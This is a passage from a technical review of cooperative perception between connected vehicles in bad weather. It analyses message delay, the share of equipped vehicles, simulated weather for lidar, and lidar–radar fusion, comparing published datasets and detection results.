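A message that arrives late reduces the room for braking. If the message age is τ, the receiving car travels a further vτ before it can react, so it needs a warning distance of at least

v(t + τ) + v²/(2μg)

A car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 metres in 100 milliseconds. In the wet-road example, the car has 78 metres to spare, so the warning could be delayed by 2.8 seconds and the car could still stop in time. In the snow example, even an instant message comes too late. For a warning about a stopped vehicle far ahead, the distance at which a peer detects it matters much more than a tenth of a second of radio delay. Delay matters more in dense traffic. If the car ahead is 20 metres away and brakes hard, 2.8 metres is a seventh of the gap.

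Delay has a much larger effect when the receiving car merges a peer's detections of moving vehicles with its own. Suppose the peer reports a car that is L metres long, and the car has moved forward by s metres since the measurement. The old box and the true box overlap over a length of L − s and together cover a length of L + s, so

IoU = (L − s)/(L + s)

For a car 4.5 metres long, the IoU falls to 0.7 when s is 0.79 metres. At 100 km/h, the car covers that distance in 29 milliseconds. The IoU falls to 0.5 after 54 milliseconds and 0.24 after 100. An AP@0.7 test would reject such a detection, although it might still be a good warning for a driver.

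Slower traffic has the same problem at longer delays. At 32 km/h a car travels its own length in half a second. *DATA* (2025) tests a correction method at delays of 300 and 500 milliseconds and shows an intersection where the displacement reaches one vehicle length.

Software can correct most of this. The usual method is to assume that the object has kept its speed and direction. *FFBL-Coop* (2026), which combines a car's detections with those of a drone, adds the object's velocity multiplied by the delay to its reported position. If the object in fact accelerated or braked at a constant rate a, the remaining error is

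½aτ²

If the reported car brakes at 6.9 m/s², the limit on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, the error is 0.03 metres after 100 milliseconds and 0.86 metres after 500. It reaches the critical 0.79 metres after about 480 milliseconds, compared with 29 without correction. The error grows more slowly on slippery roads, because a car with little grip can't change its motion quickly. It takes 640 milliseconds to reach 0.79 metres with the coefficient for a wet road, and 900 with the coefficient for snow.

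These figures assume that the peer measured the object's speed exactly. A speed error of 1 metre per second adds half a metre of position error after 500 milliseconds. Turning cars are also harder to predict, as the tests in *DATA* illustrate, and sideways errors matter more because cars are narrow. For a car 2 metres wide, a sideways shift of 0.35 metres lowers the IoU to 0.7. More complex methods predict motion from the object's recent path, but *EgoRefine* (2026) points out that predictions from the sender's past data can hardly account for changes during the delay.

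Experiments confirm that correcting for delay recovers most of the lost accuracy. In *CoopTrack* (2025), a 500-millisecond delay in data from roadside sensors reduced average precision by 15.3% without motion prediction and by 3.8% with it. A score for tracking objects over time fell by 31.8% without prediction and by 6.8% with it.

However, detection scores do not always fall steadily as the delay grows. *CoAnchor* (2026) reports that the scores of TraF-Align, a feature-sharing method, first dropped and then partly recovered at longer delays. This may be because the network had learned to give very old data less weight. If so, a good score at a long delay may show only that the receiving car is ignoring data from other cars.

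### How many cars need radios

So far the examples have assumed that a suitable peer exists. Let p be the equipped share, the fraction of vehicles that can send and receive V2V messages. A stopped vehicle then transmits its own position with probability p. If n other vehicles are close enough to detect it, the probability that at least one of them is equipped is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The second expression comes from multiplying the chances that each vehicle lacks a radio, and it grows quickly with n. Fog reduces n because a vehicle has to be closer to detect the hazard. On a motorway with 60 vehicles per kilometre, about 24 are within 200 metres of a given point, but only about 5 are within 40 metres.

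| Equipped share | Hazard itself transmits | At least one of 5 vehicles (40 m range) | At least one of 24 vehicles (200 m range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 71% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 92% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | over 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99% |

With 10% of vehicles equipped, shortening the sensor range from 200 to 40 metres cuts the chance of a report from 92% to 41%. Object messages still do much better than status messages at this share.

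The formula assumes that vehicles are equipped independently of each other, but equipped vehicles may cluster, for instance in company fleets that drive together, which leaves other stretches of road without any. It also assumes that an equipped vehicle within range always detects the hazard. If each one detects it only half the time, the chance that at least one does so, with five vehicles and a 30% share, falls from 83% to 56%. Even this may be too high, because the same fog affects all the sensors, so they tend to fail together.

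These probabilities apply to a receiving car that already has a radio. Across all traffic, the chance that both vehicles in an encounter have one is roughly p², according to an estimate in ITS Digest's *Performance-Based Standards Needed for V2V Communication*, which presents the position of the industry association ITS America. If 10% of vehicles are equipped, that is one encounter in a hundred.

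More detailed simulations support the general pattern. In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2025) simulated a motorway with 60 vehicles per kilometre and sensors that reach 200 metres. They counted the receiving car as aware of a vehicle if it located that vehicle to within 5 metres. The car was aware of more than 88% of vehicles up to 300 metres away when 30% of vehicles were equipped, and more than 97% when 50% were equipped. The simple formula gives higher figures, partly because it ignores lost messages and vehicles that block each other's view.

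The simulation did not include fog, but it tested less accurate sensors, whose position errors grew to about 5 metres at a distance of 100 metres. With these sensors, awareness fell by 10 to 24% and reached only about 80% even when every vehicle was equipped. Phantom objects increased as more vehicles were equipped, especially when both the sensors and the satellite positions were inaccurate. Some phantoms appeared even with accurate data. If another vehicle reports two vehicles close together, the software may match the wrong one to the receiving car's own detection and leave the other as an extra object. Most of these phantoms were at short distances, where they are most likely to cause needless braking.

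Results from recorded city traffic are less encouraging. In *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used recordings of intersections in four Chinese cities and of American roads. They added up the risk whenever one road user could not perceive another, using a measure that rose with relative speed and fell with the square of the distance. They then compared the average for the tenth of road users at greatest risk. For encounters between vehicles in Changchun, 92% of the original risk remained when 25% of vehicles were equipped, 82% at 50%, 42% at 90% and 1% at 100%.

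The slow start arises partly because the score counts only each road user's worst encounter, so one dangerous neighbour without a radio can keep it high. *Mitigating Vulnerable Road Users Occlusion Risk Via Collective Perception* (2024), an earlier study, used a different measure and found that equipping 25% of cars reduced the occlusion of pedestrians and cyclists by at least 40%.

Another reason is that vehicles without radios could not receive warnings. When Wang and colleagues let every vehicle receive warnings but only equipped ones send them, a 25% share of equipped vehicles worked better than 75% had in the conventional system. In Tianjin, the risk score fell from 124 to 18, compared with 43 for the conventional system at 75%. Putting cheap receivers in ordinary cars might therefore improve safety more at first than adding cars that can both send and receive.

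On a merging lane, a quarter of the risk remained even when all vehicles were equipped, because some vehicles were out of sight of all the others. Status messages should solve this for vehicles, but not for pedestrians without radios. Fog would make the problem worse because it hides a pedestrian from everyone beyond a certain distance, whereas a lorry hides the pedestrian only from the vehicles behind it.

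### Which vehicles a car needs to know about

Counting the vehicles a car is aware of gives equal weight to a harmless one 300 metres away and a dangerous one in the next lane. In *Awareness Assessment of Connected Vehicles in Highway Driving*, Avedisov, Sakr and colleagues (2021) propose a framework called perceived safety, which identifies the vehicles critical to a car's safety and checks whether the car is aware of them.

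Suppose a car travelling at 80 km/h is about to move into a lane where another car is approaching from behind at 120 km/h. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes to 80 km/h. With a speed difference of 11.1 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 17 metres during the reaction and by another 16 metres during braking on a wet road (μ = 0.4) or 31 metres on snow (μ = 0.2). The approaching car is therefore critical if it is within about 32 metres on the wet road or 48 metres on snow. If the first car's sensors reach only 40 metres to the rear in fog, they cover the critical zone on the wet road but not on snow. A received message that places the approaching car 45 metres back would rule out the lane change on snow, even if the position were off by a metre or two.

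Avedisov and colleagues applied their framework to experimental data from motorway traffic with different equipped shares. Object messages made cars aware of significantly more of the critical vehicles when the share was low or medium. At high shares, status messages alone gave full awareness and put less load on the radio channel. The probabilities above explain this difference. At a share of 10%, there is a 10% chance that a critical vehicle can report itself and a 41% chance that at least one of five neighbours can report it. At 95%, it can nearly always report itself, so the neighbours' messages mostly repeat information the receiving car already has.

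## Sharing lidar data in simulated weather

Most researchers test V2V in fog by adding simulated weather to clear-weather data, because real traffic never repeats itself exactly enough to compare the same scene with and without fog. The vehicles and their positions stay the same, and only the weather changes. Researchers could just as easily leave out the other cars' data to score the receiving car alone, but few studies report that score.

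### Cameras in the rain

An early study from the University of Tübingen, *Environment-aware Development of Robust Vision-based Cooperative Perception Systems* (2019), used cameras instead of lidar. Volk, von Bernuth and Bringmann simulated traffic in rain of up to 90 millimetres an hour. They drew falling rain into every camera image and used ray tracing, which follows individual rays of light, to add drops on the windscreen. A neural network detected vehicles in the images, and the simulator's depth data provided the distance to each one. Equipped vehicles broadcast their own positions and their detections, with delays of 5 to 22 milliseconds that other researchers had measured between real cars.

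On a simulated rural road, the receiving car followed two vehicles, and the nearer one had a radio. The intersection had 15 other vehicles and the motorway had 20, with a random 20% or 40% of them equipped. The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.3.

| Rain (mm/h) | Rural road, alone | Rural road, shared | Intersection, alone | Intersection, 40% equipped | Motorway, alone | Motorway, 40% equipped |
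|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.2 | 37.8 | 15.9 | 33.0 | 10.6 | 28.3 |
| 10 | 23.5 | 39.5 | 15.6 | 31.6 | 7.9 | 26.4 |
| 30 | 12.5 | 38.8 | 15.5 | 31.3 | 4.2 | 25.4 |
| 50 | 11.3 | 38.5 | 14.7 | 29.7 | 1.5 | 24.5 |
| 90 | 1.7 | 31.3 | 8.6 | 22.6 | 0.0 | 23.8 |

On the rural road, the gain from sharing grew from 6 points in dry weather to 30 in the heaviest rain, and on the motorway it grew from 18 to 24. At the intersection it shrank from 17 to 14, or from 6 to 3 when only 20% of vehicles were equipped. Rain doesn't always make sharing more valuable, because it also impairs the lidar of the cars that send the data.

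Much of the gain in heavy rain probably came from equipped cars broadcasting their own positions rather than from shared detections. At 90 millimetres an hour, the receiving car detected nothing on the motorway by itself, and the other cars probably detected almost nothing either, since they used the same detection method in the same rain. If so, the score of 24 must come almost entirely from the broadcast positions, which simple status messages could also have provided. Volk and colleagues also name the sender's own position as one reason for the advantage on the rural road.

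They attribute part of the camera's weakness in rain to its training data. The group later found that training camera networks on simulated bad weather made their detections significantly more robust (Gamerdinger, Volk and colleagues, 2024, *Robust Local and Cooperative Perception Under Varying Environmental Conditions*). A car with a network trained this way would do better alone, so it would probably gain less from sharing than the table suggests.

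### Adding weather to a lidar scan

Nearly all simulated datasets for cooperative perception come from the driving simulator CARLA. It has settings for rain and fog, but they don't affect its simulated lidar, as Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024) point out in their paper on the SCOPE dataset. The lidar also loses points at random regardless of distance, and its beams don't widen as they travel. Researchers who want lidar data in bad weather therefore have to alter the scans afterwards.

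Teufel and colleagues simulated rain for DenoiseCP-Net, their system for sharing lidar data in bad weather, by filling the space around the lidar with virtual drops. The drop sizes follow measurements of real rain, up to 6 millimetres. For each point in the scan, the program traces a narrow cone of rays, representing the widening laser beam, and counts how many hit a drop. If few do, the point stays where it is. If many do, the program checks whether a single drop accounts for a large enough share of the hits to reflect enough light for a false measurement. If one does, the program moves the point to that drop. Otherwise it deletes the point.

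The program simulates snow in the same way but with larger particles. The published size distribution gives the diameter of each flake after melting, so the program multiplies that diameter by up to 5. The factor is low for wet, compact snow and high for dry, feathery flakes.

Fog contains too many droplets to trace one by one, so the program uses a probabilistic model to choose which lidar points to change and how, depending on the visibility. Teufel and colleagues fitted this model to recordings from a fog chamber.

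Several other studies use LISA, a program that calculates how raindrops of different sizes scatter laser light. It removes more lidar points at longer distances and adds false ones close to the car. According to *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues, 2026), LISA simulates fog by weakening the signal evenly and adding random errors to the measured distances.

These models cover particles in the air but not drops on the lidar's window or the spray and loose snow that vehicles throw up. Adding weather to a finished recording also doesn't change how the cars drive, so they keep the speeds and spacing of a clear day.

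In DenoiseCP-Net's tests, all the cars in a scene had the same weather settings, so a peer's lidar was always about as impaired as the receiving car's. Assuming uniform fog probably makes V2V look less useful than it is, because it leaves out peers that are outside a fog patch.

### DenoiseCP-Net

Teufel and colleagues added four kinds of weather to OPV2V, a dataset of 73 clear-weather scenes from CARLA, each with two to seven equipped cars and some ordinary traffic. The viewing distance was 70 to 200 metres in light fog and 30 to 100 metres in dense fog, and snow fell at 5 to 20 millimetres an hour. They trained a separate network for each kind of weather, so every network was tested on conditions like those in its training data.

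In each scene, one randomly chosen car is the receiver. Ten times a second, every equipped car within 70 metres sends it a grid marking which small cells of space contain lidar points. The receiver's network processes its own grid and the received grids in two parallel branches and merges them at several stages. If a cell appears in both branches, the network keeps the larger value of each feature. It carries over all other cells unchanged. A detector then uses the merged grid to predict boxes around the objects it detects.

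Another branch of the network labels each cell in the car's own grid as weather noise or a real surface, and the car deletes the noise before sending the grid to others. This filter identified more than 99.7% of the noise cells in every kind of weather, but in dense fog it also deleted almost 3% of the real cells. Teufel and colleagues trained and tested the filter on noise from the same simulator, although they report that its accuracy is comparable to published results for filters on real data.

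The table shows the detection scores and the average amount of data each car sent, excluding message overhead. In the "mixed" tests, half of the peers filtered their data.

| Weather | AP@0.7, unfiltered | AP@0.7, filtered | AP@0.7, mixed | Mbit/s, unfiltered | Mbit/s, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 83.05 | – | – | 14.40 | – |
| Rain | 80.82 | 80.86 | 80.34 | 14.33 | 13.26 |
| Snow | 61.29 | 61.29 | 57.59 | 14.93 | 11.41 |
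| Light fog | 66.85 | 67.12 | 67.13 | 11.37 | 11.01 |
| Dense fog | 33.98 | 33.11 | 33.12 | 8.61 | 6.64 |

The clear-weather rate is equivalent to 180 kilobytes per scan. Fog reduces the amount of data even without a filter, because fewer laser pulses return from real objects. Filtering cut the data most in snow, by 23.6% on average. At the heaviest snow settings it cut the data rate by 62.3%, from 15.66 to 5.91 megabits per second, so most of the cells came from snowflakes. In the densest fog it cut the rate by 52.3%. Teufel and colleagues give no detection scores for these extremes, so the finding that filtering hardly affects detection applies only to the averages.

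Filtering also saved a little computing time. In snow, the network took 67.4 milliseconds per scan with unfiltered data from peers and 63.1 with filtered data, compared with 55.7 in clear weather. These times come from a powerful server processor, and a car's computer would probably be slower.

Removing the peers' noise left the AP at exactly 61.29, so their noise can't explain the 22-point loss in snow. The more likely causes are missing returns from real objects and noise in the receiving car's own scan. In *Understanding and Repairing Cooperative Perception under Adverse Weather*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the points around a car can make a cooperative detector miss it.

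In snow, tests in which only some of the peers filtered their data scored almost 4 points lower than tests in which all or none did. The network may find it harder to combine filtered and unfiltered data, although some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs. Real traffic would include this mix unless all manufacturers adopted the same filter.

The low score in dense fog partly reflects the design of the test. Teufel and colleagues evaluated detections up to 140 metres ahead of and behind the receiving car. If every lidar reaches 50 metres, a peer at the 70-metre limit can extend the view to at most 120 metres, so some cars in the test area were probably beyond the range of every lidar that could contribute. The limit also excludes peers farther ahead, which can give the earliest warning of a stopped vehicle.

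Teufel and colleagues report no score for the receiving car alone, which is the biggest gap in these results. Without that score, readers can see how much bad weather lowers performance when cars share data, but not how much sharing improves it.

*Perception for connected autonomous vehicles under adverse weather conditions* (Tsakmakopoulou and Moustakas, 2024) addresses the benefit of V2V in fog more directly. Tsakmakopoulou and Moustakas combined their own method with S-AdaFusion, an existing system for cooperative detection with lidar. Yazgan and colleagues report that V2V communication helped to offset the effect of fog in this study, but they don't say by how much.

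### Training without bad weather

DenoiseCP-Net's networks were trained on simulated snow before they were tested in snow, but a car on the road will also meet conditions that its training data did not include. *V2X-DGW* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains a cooperative detector only on clear-weather scans from OPV2V and tests it in simulated fog, rain and snow. The cars in this system share features.

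During training, the method makes a degraded copy of each clear scan. It cuts the lidar's range to between 50% and 80% of its original value, deletes some points at random, shifts others and adds noise. These changes don't imitate any particular kind of weather. The network then learns to produce similar features for the clear scan and its degraded copy. It compares an individual car's features only where both versions contain points, because it can't recover an object that has vanished completely. The training also keeps the features of different cars distinct.

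The table compares the detector's AP@0.7 on OPV2V with its score after ordinary training. It also includes AdvGRL, an earlier method that Li and colleagues trained with extra foggy scans that had no vehicle labels.

| Training | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scans only | 79.5 | 59.4 | 58.3 | 47.0 |
| AdvGRL, with unlabelled foggy scans | 80.6 | 60.9 | 62.9 | 51.7 |
| V2X-DGW | 81.5 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 58.4 |

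V2X-DGW did better than AdvGRL even in fog, the one kind of bad weather in AdvGRL's training data. Most of the improvement came from the degraded copies, which alone raised the score in snow from 47.0 to 56.7. The other parts of the method added less than 2 points. On V2XSet, another simulated dataset, V2X-DGW improved the scores by 4 points in fog and by 10 in rain and snow. This training would probably help a single car too, so these gains do not come from V2V.

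Li and colleagues also varied the number of cooperating cars. In rain and snow, most of the other methods sometimes performed worse as more cars joined, because each additional car also contributed damaged data. The peers' noise made almost no difference to DenoiseCP-Net. This may be because DenoiseCP-Net was trained on noisy data, whereas most of the other methods were trained only on clear scans. A car that receives data from peers in bad weather should therefore have a network trained for such data. Otherwise, it may do better with fewer peers.

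The reported effect of rain varies widely between studies. Rain lowered AP@0.7 by only 2 points for DenoiseCP-Net, but by 21 points for the ordinary detector in the table. Training can't fully explain the difference. Yazgan and colleagues also trained on clear weather and, like Li and colleagues, simulated rain with LISA. Their lidar-only system lost just 6 points of AP@0.5 in light traffic with 40 millimetres of rain an hour, while Li and colleagues' detector lost 17 points at the same IoU threshold. The simulated rain rate and the choice of detector probably matter too. Measurements of real lidars fit the smaller losses better, as long as the sensor's window stays dry.

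### Adver-City and SCOPE

Karvat and Givigi (2024) created *Adver-City*, a dataset for bad weather, instead of adding weather to existing scenes. It contains about 24,000 frames from 110 simulated scenes, each with three equipped cars and two roadside units. They used American crash statistics to choose five road layouts, focusing on deadly types of crash in which poor visibility often plays a part. They simulated each layout in light and dense traffic and in eleven combinations of weather and time of day.

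Adver-City includes glare from the sun, which earlier simulated datasets for cooperative perception did not. Sharing is better suited to glare than to fog because glare affects only cameras that point towards the sun. In one scene, glare heavily affects the receiving car's front camera, while the roadside cameras have a clear view of the same street.

Karvat and Givigi tested CoBEVT, a cooperative detector that uses lidar and cameras. After training on OPV2V, it had an AP@0.5 of 46.7 in clear daytime weather with light traffic and 38.7 in fog. After further training on Adver-City, it surprisingly scored higher in fog (59.8) than in clear weather (56.6). The two tests are not directly comparable, because the second covered only an urban intersection and included data from roadside units.

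CARLA's idealised lidar probably helped detectors cope with the simulated fog, which changed the camera images but left the lidar scans intact. A detector could therefore learn to rely on lidar when the images were poor, but real fog degrades lidar too. Yazgan and colleagues used LISA to degrade Adver-City's lidar scans, then tested detectors trained only on clear weather. In light traffic, the AP@0.5 of Where2comm, a cooperative system that uses only lidar, fell from 69.5 in clear air to 36.0 in fog. BM2CP, which uses lidar and cameras, fell from 67.4 to 33.0. These losses of about 34 points are far larger than the 8 points that CoBEVT lost with intact lidar. The original Adver-City is therefore more useful for testing cameras than for estimating how fog affects shared lidar data.

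Its camera images also have limits. Karvat and Givigi used a statistical measure of similarity to compare its rainy images with those in three real datasets. Two of the real datasets resembled each other more than either resembled the simulated images. The third, recorded in Canada, differed from those two even more than the simulated images did, because many of its pictures had raindrops on the lens.

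To address the lidar problem in SCOPE, Gamerdinger and colleagues replaced CARLA's lidar with models based on six months of measurements with real sensors, then added rain and fog with the methods described above. SCOPE has 17,600 frames from 44 scenes, including a tunnel, roundabouts and digital copies of streets in Karlsruhe and Tübingen. Rain falls at 10, 20 or 40 millimetres an hour, fog has three densities, and there is no snow. Up to 20 cars and 4 roadside units share data in a scene.

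Gamerdinger and colleagues specify how to score detectors on SCOPE, including by the data rate each one needs, but they publish no detection results. The dataset could supply the comparison that most of these studies lack, because it stores each car's data separately and includes clear, rainy and foggy versions of every scene. Researchers could run the same detector on each version with and without data from other cars, and measure whether the gain from sharing grows or shrinks as the weather gets worse. Equipped cars make up 25% to 50% of the road users in each scene, and researchers could test lower shares by ignoring some of them.

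## Adding radar to the shared data in simulated weather

Filtering and better training recover only part of what lidar loses in fog, because neither can restore laser pulses that never return to the sensor. Fog barely weakens radar signals, so several research groups have added 4D radar to the data that simulated cars share.

### What radar adds and what it costs

Radar works in fog and also measures speed directly. The frequency of an echo shifts when an object approaches or recedes (the Doppler effect), so a single measurement gives both the distance of a point and its speed along the line of sight. Most lidars estimate speed by comparing successive scans.

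Radar's main weakness is its coarse angular resolution. *CoVeRaP* (Song, Ku and colleagues, 2025) used two cars, each with a small 77 GHz radar. Its listed settings imply that the radar could separate objects about 20 centimetres apart in distance, but its horizontal resolution was 15 degrees and its vertical resolution 60 degrees. At 20 metres, 15 degrees spans about 5 metres, more than the length of most cars. Radars with more antennas have finer angular resolution but still produce far fewer points than lidar.

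A second radar in another place can make up for some of this. Suppose the receiving car is behind the van and a peer is beside the van. The receiving car's radar measures the van's position along the road precisely and its sideways position poorly, while the peer's radar does the opposite. The same applies to speed. The receiving car's radar can't measure the speed of a car crossing its line of sight at a right angle, but a peer on the side street would measure that car's full speed.

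Song and colleagues recorded a moving car in a car park with one radar behind it and one at its side. Merging the features from both radars gave better detections than either view alone. At a strict IoU threshold of 0.9, average precision was up to nine times higher, although the single-view scores at that threshold were probably very low. The gain would probably be smaller in traffic, because the target followed a planned route, satellite positioning was accurate to centimetres, and each recording supplied both training and test frames.

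One advantage of the sparse radar data is that they take little bandwidth to send. Song and colleagues selected the 128 strongest points in each frame and then kept only the top fifth, about 25. Even all 128 points, with five four-byte numbers each, would need only 0.2 megabits per second at ten frames a second. DenoiseCP-Net needed about 14 megabits per second for compressed lidar data in clear weather. Radars with finer angular resolution produce more points and would need more bandwidth. The saving applies mainly when cars share raw points, because a grid of features can take up as much space for a few points as for many.

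### V2X-R: cleaning lidar features with radar

In *V2X-R*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used CARLA and OpenCDA, a tool for simulating cooperative driving, to create the first simulated dataset for cooperative perception with cameras, lidar and 4D radar. The dataset covers 12,079 moments in traffic, recorded from an average of three viewpoints each, and includes foggy and snowy versions of the lidar scans. The test fog is labelled 0.060. If this is the extinction coefficient per metre, visibility is about 50 metres.

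The simulated radar is simpler than a real one. Yazgan and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover the full circle around the car, and that it records whether a point is moving but not how fast.

Huang and colleagues' detection system has four stages:

1. Each vehicle turns its lidar points and its radar points into two separate grids of features, both seen from above.
2. The receiving car merges the grids from different vehicles.
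3. It combines the lidar features with the radar features.
4. A detector predicts boxes from the result.

For bad weather, the system uses a diffusion model to clean the lidar features before combining them with the radar features. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise in a series of small steps. This one starts from lidar features corrupted by fog or snow and uses the radar features to guide each step. For example, a cluster of lidar returns with a matching radar echo probably comes from a vehicle, while a similar cluster without an echo may be fog.

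According to the paper's summary, this module improved detection by up to 5.73% in fog and 6.70% in snow. These were the largest gains among several fusion methods, measured in points of average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.7, with box height included. The score of AttFuse, a feature-sharing method, rose from 62.89 to 68.64 in fog, and the score of a shared version of L4DR rose from 59.10 to 65.80 in snow.

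In both cases the baseline was the same cooperative system with lidar and radar but without the diffusion model, so the gains measure the value of cleaning the features. They don't show how much a car benefits from adding radar or from receiving other cars' data.

Cleaning lidar data without radar can help about as much. Ma and colleagues trained a filter to recognise the false lidar points in V2X-R and applied it to the peers' scans. It raised the AP@0.7 of a lidar-only version of AttFuse, trained on clear and foggy scans, by 6.9 points in fog and 8.4 in snow. Unlike the radar experiment, Ma and colleagues measured box overlap from above and ignored height, so the absolute scores are not comparable, but the gains are similar in size. *CoReQ* (2026), a more recent study of lidar and radar on the same data, also ignores height.

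The filter had advantages that a real car would lack. Its training data included labels for every false point, and Ma and colleagues set it in advance for fog or snow. It was also slow, raising the typical processing time from 0.3 to 1.5 seconds on six foggy examples.

Training made an even bigger difference than filtering. The AttFuse model trained only on clear scans scored 38.3 in fog, while the one also trained on foggy scans scored 61.5. Adding radar to a detector that was never trained in fog may therefore produce a large gain, part of which retraining alone could have achieved.

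Ma and colleagues also replaced parts of clear V2X-R scans with their foggy or snowy versions and counted how many vehicles a lidar-only cooperative detector then missed. Of 22,642 correct detections, it lost 9,703 when only the returns inside the vehicle boxes were foggy and 5,774 when only the surroundings were. With snow, it lost 4,739 when only the returns inside the boxes were changed and 10,092 when only the surroundings were. Removing false points around the vehicles should therefore help more in snow, which fits the results of both experiments. Radar is more useful in fog because much of the damage is to the vehicle's own lidar returns, and radar provides separate evidence that the vehicle exists.

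Simulated snow may also be easier to handle than real snow. On K-Radar, Li and colleagues found that L4DR lost more than half its score in real heavy snow, although that test used a single car and different scenes.

### Letting each sensor check the other

A system that combines lidar and radar can also do worse than one that uses only radar, because corrupted lidar features can degrade good radar features. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this problem in three ways in *Hybrid Robust Collaborative Perception with LiDAR-4D Radar Fusion under Adverse Weather Conditions*.

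Their system, HRCP, handles lidar and radar data differently during transmission to suit the physical properties of each. Radar points are few and nearly immune to fog, while lidar points are numerous and need cleaning. HRCP then uses gates, which multiply features by a learned weight. Lidar features help set the weights for radar and vice versa, so evidence that only one sensor supports can count for less. The gates could also suppress a real vehicle that only the radar can detect, so another module restores features in areas that the weather has degraded or the gates have suppressed.

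Yang and colleagues report that HRCP outperforms earlier systems in bad weather, but the gain attributed to radar depends on which lidar-only system is used for comparison. Ma and colleagues quote an AP@0.7 of 50.3 in fog and 51.8 in snow for a lidar-only version of HRCP. They list 61.5 in fog and 45.5 in snow for the publicly released AttFuse model trained on foggy scans, which also uses only lidar. In fog, the gain would therefore be about 11 points larger when measured against lidar-only HRCP than against AttFuse.

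### Using radar to find moving objects

Yazgan and colleagues make more use of radar's speed measurements. They added 4D radar and LISA's lidar degradation to two existing simulated datasets to create OPV2V-R, which has clear weather, and Adver-City-R, which has rain and fog. Both contain actual radar speeds, unlike V2X-R.

A radar on a moving car measures relative speed, so even a parked car appears to approach. To find an object's own speed, the system adds back the receiving car's motion along the line of sight:

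v = v_rel + v_car · u

Here v_rel is the measured speed, negative for an approaching object, v_car is the car's velocity and u is a vector of length 1 that points from the radar to the object. If the car drives at 25 metres per second towards a stopped van, the radar measures −25, and adding 25 gives zero. If the van is driving in the same direction as the car at 20 metres per second, the radar measures −5 and the corrected speed is 20. For a parked vehicle 60 degrees to one side, the radar measures −12.5, and adding the car's speed in that direction, 25 × cos 60° = 12.5, again gives zero.

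Radar points are sparse, so the system adds points from earlier frames and uses the corrected speeds to update their positions. It leaves stationary points where they were and moves the others along the line of sight by their speed multiplied by the elapsed time. For example, a point receding at 10 metres per second moves one metre farther away if its frame is 0.1 seconds old. The correction misses motion across the line of sight, so crossing vehicles still leave a smear of old points. The network also receives each point's corrected speed along with its position.

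The system then creates a "Doppler mask", a map from above in which moving objects stand out. Each cell gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(|v| − ε)))

The threshold ε separates moving from stationary points, and τ controls how sharp the separation is. For example, with a threshold of 0.5 metres per second and a τ of 4, a parked car scores 0.12 and one moving at 2 metres per second scores 0.998. The system can also widen the high-scoring areas so a few radar points cover more of a vehicle.

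Before merging the cars' data, the network multiplies the features in each cell by 1 + γM, where M is the mask score and γ is a learned strength. This strengthens the features in moving areas and leaves those in stationary areas roughly unchanged. After merging, the network uses the mask again to decide which parts of the combined map to weight most.

This design helps least with a van stopped in the lane, the most important hazard in the earlier examples. The van gets almost no boost because its corrected speed is zero. The radar still detects it, but the system has to distinguish its echo from those of signs, barriers and parked cars.

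### Results in rain and fog

Yazgan and colleagues built two versions of their system. In BM2CP, they replaced the lidar with radar and kept the cameras. In Where2comm, they added radar to the lidar. They trained both on clear-weather data from OPV2V-R and tested them on Adver-City-R without further training. The table gives AP@0.5, and "with speed" marks the versions with the speed features and the Doppler mask.

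| Traffic and weather | Lidar + camera | Radar + camera | Radar + camera, with speed | Lidar | Lidar + radar | Lidar + radar, with speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, clear | 67.37 | 60.64 | 64.81 | 69.54 | 72.51 | 74.79 |
| Light, rain at 40 mm/h | 65.27 | 59.11 | 63.91 | 63.51 | 72.23 | 75.20 |
| Light, fog | 32.97 | 60.84 | 65.12 | 36.00 | 63.07 | 64.93 |
| Light, fog and rain | 28.05 | 59.72 | 65.00 | 33.60 | 60.50 | 63.12 |
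| Dense, fog | 34.32 | 45.55 | 53.37 | 35.77 | 53.11 | 56.80 |

In fog and light traffic, replacing lidar with radar nearly doubled the score, from 32.97 to 65.12. Adding radar to lidar raised the score from 36.00 to 64.93. Yazgan and colleagues credit much of this improvement to the Doppler mask, but plain radar accounts for 28 of the 32 points gained in the first case and 27 of the 29 in the second. The speed modules helped more in dense traffic, where they added 8 points to the score for radar and camera.

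In clear weather and in rain, lidar with camera did slightly better than radar with camera. Over the whole benchmark, swapping lidar for plain radar lowered the score from 48.9 to 47.3. The mask then added 5.5 points, the speed features 0.4 and the earlier frames 2.2.

Lidar contributed little in fog once radar was available. With the speed modules, the system with radar and camera did as well as the one with lidar and radar in light traffic, and better when rain was added. The system with lidar and radar scored 10 points lower in fog than in clear weather, even though its radar data had not changed. It had never trained on foggy lidar scans, so it may have relied on them too heavily, the problem that HRCP's gates address.

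Yazgan and colleagues also retrained AttFuse with Huang and colleagues' diffusion model on 360-degree radar data. It reached an AP@0.5 of 55.6 over the whole benchmark, compared with 64.7 for Where2comm with radar and the speed modules. At an IoU of 0.7 the gap was smaller, 47.0 against 51.1. The diffusion system took 108 milliseconds per frame, and Where2comm took 58. A car whose lidar scans ten times a second has 100 milliseconds to process each scan, so the diffusion system would fall behind on the same hardware.

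None of these tests includes the receiving car using its own radar without shared data, which might give much of the same improvement. Sharing data would still help the car detect vehicles hidden behind others, which its own radar often can't detect either.

### Late messages and position errors

Yazgan and colleagues repeated the test in combined fog and heavy rain with delays of up to 600 milliseconds. The lidar and radar combination with the speed modules had the highest AP@0.5 without delay, but radar and camera did best from 200 to 600 milliseconds. SlimComm, an earlier lidar and radar system from the same group, had the most stable scores, probably because it sends only selected data and depends less on exact timing.

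Yazgan and colleagues suggest that the speed measurements make the radar and camera system less sensitive to delayed data. This can't be the full explanation, because the lidar and radar system used the same modules but was much more sensitive to delay. The two systems also merge data differently, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the sensors from the effect of the fusion method.

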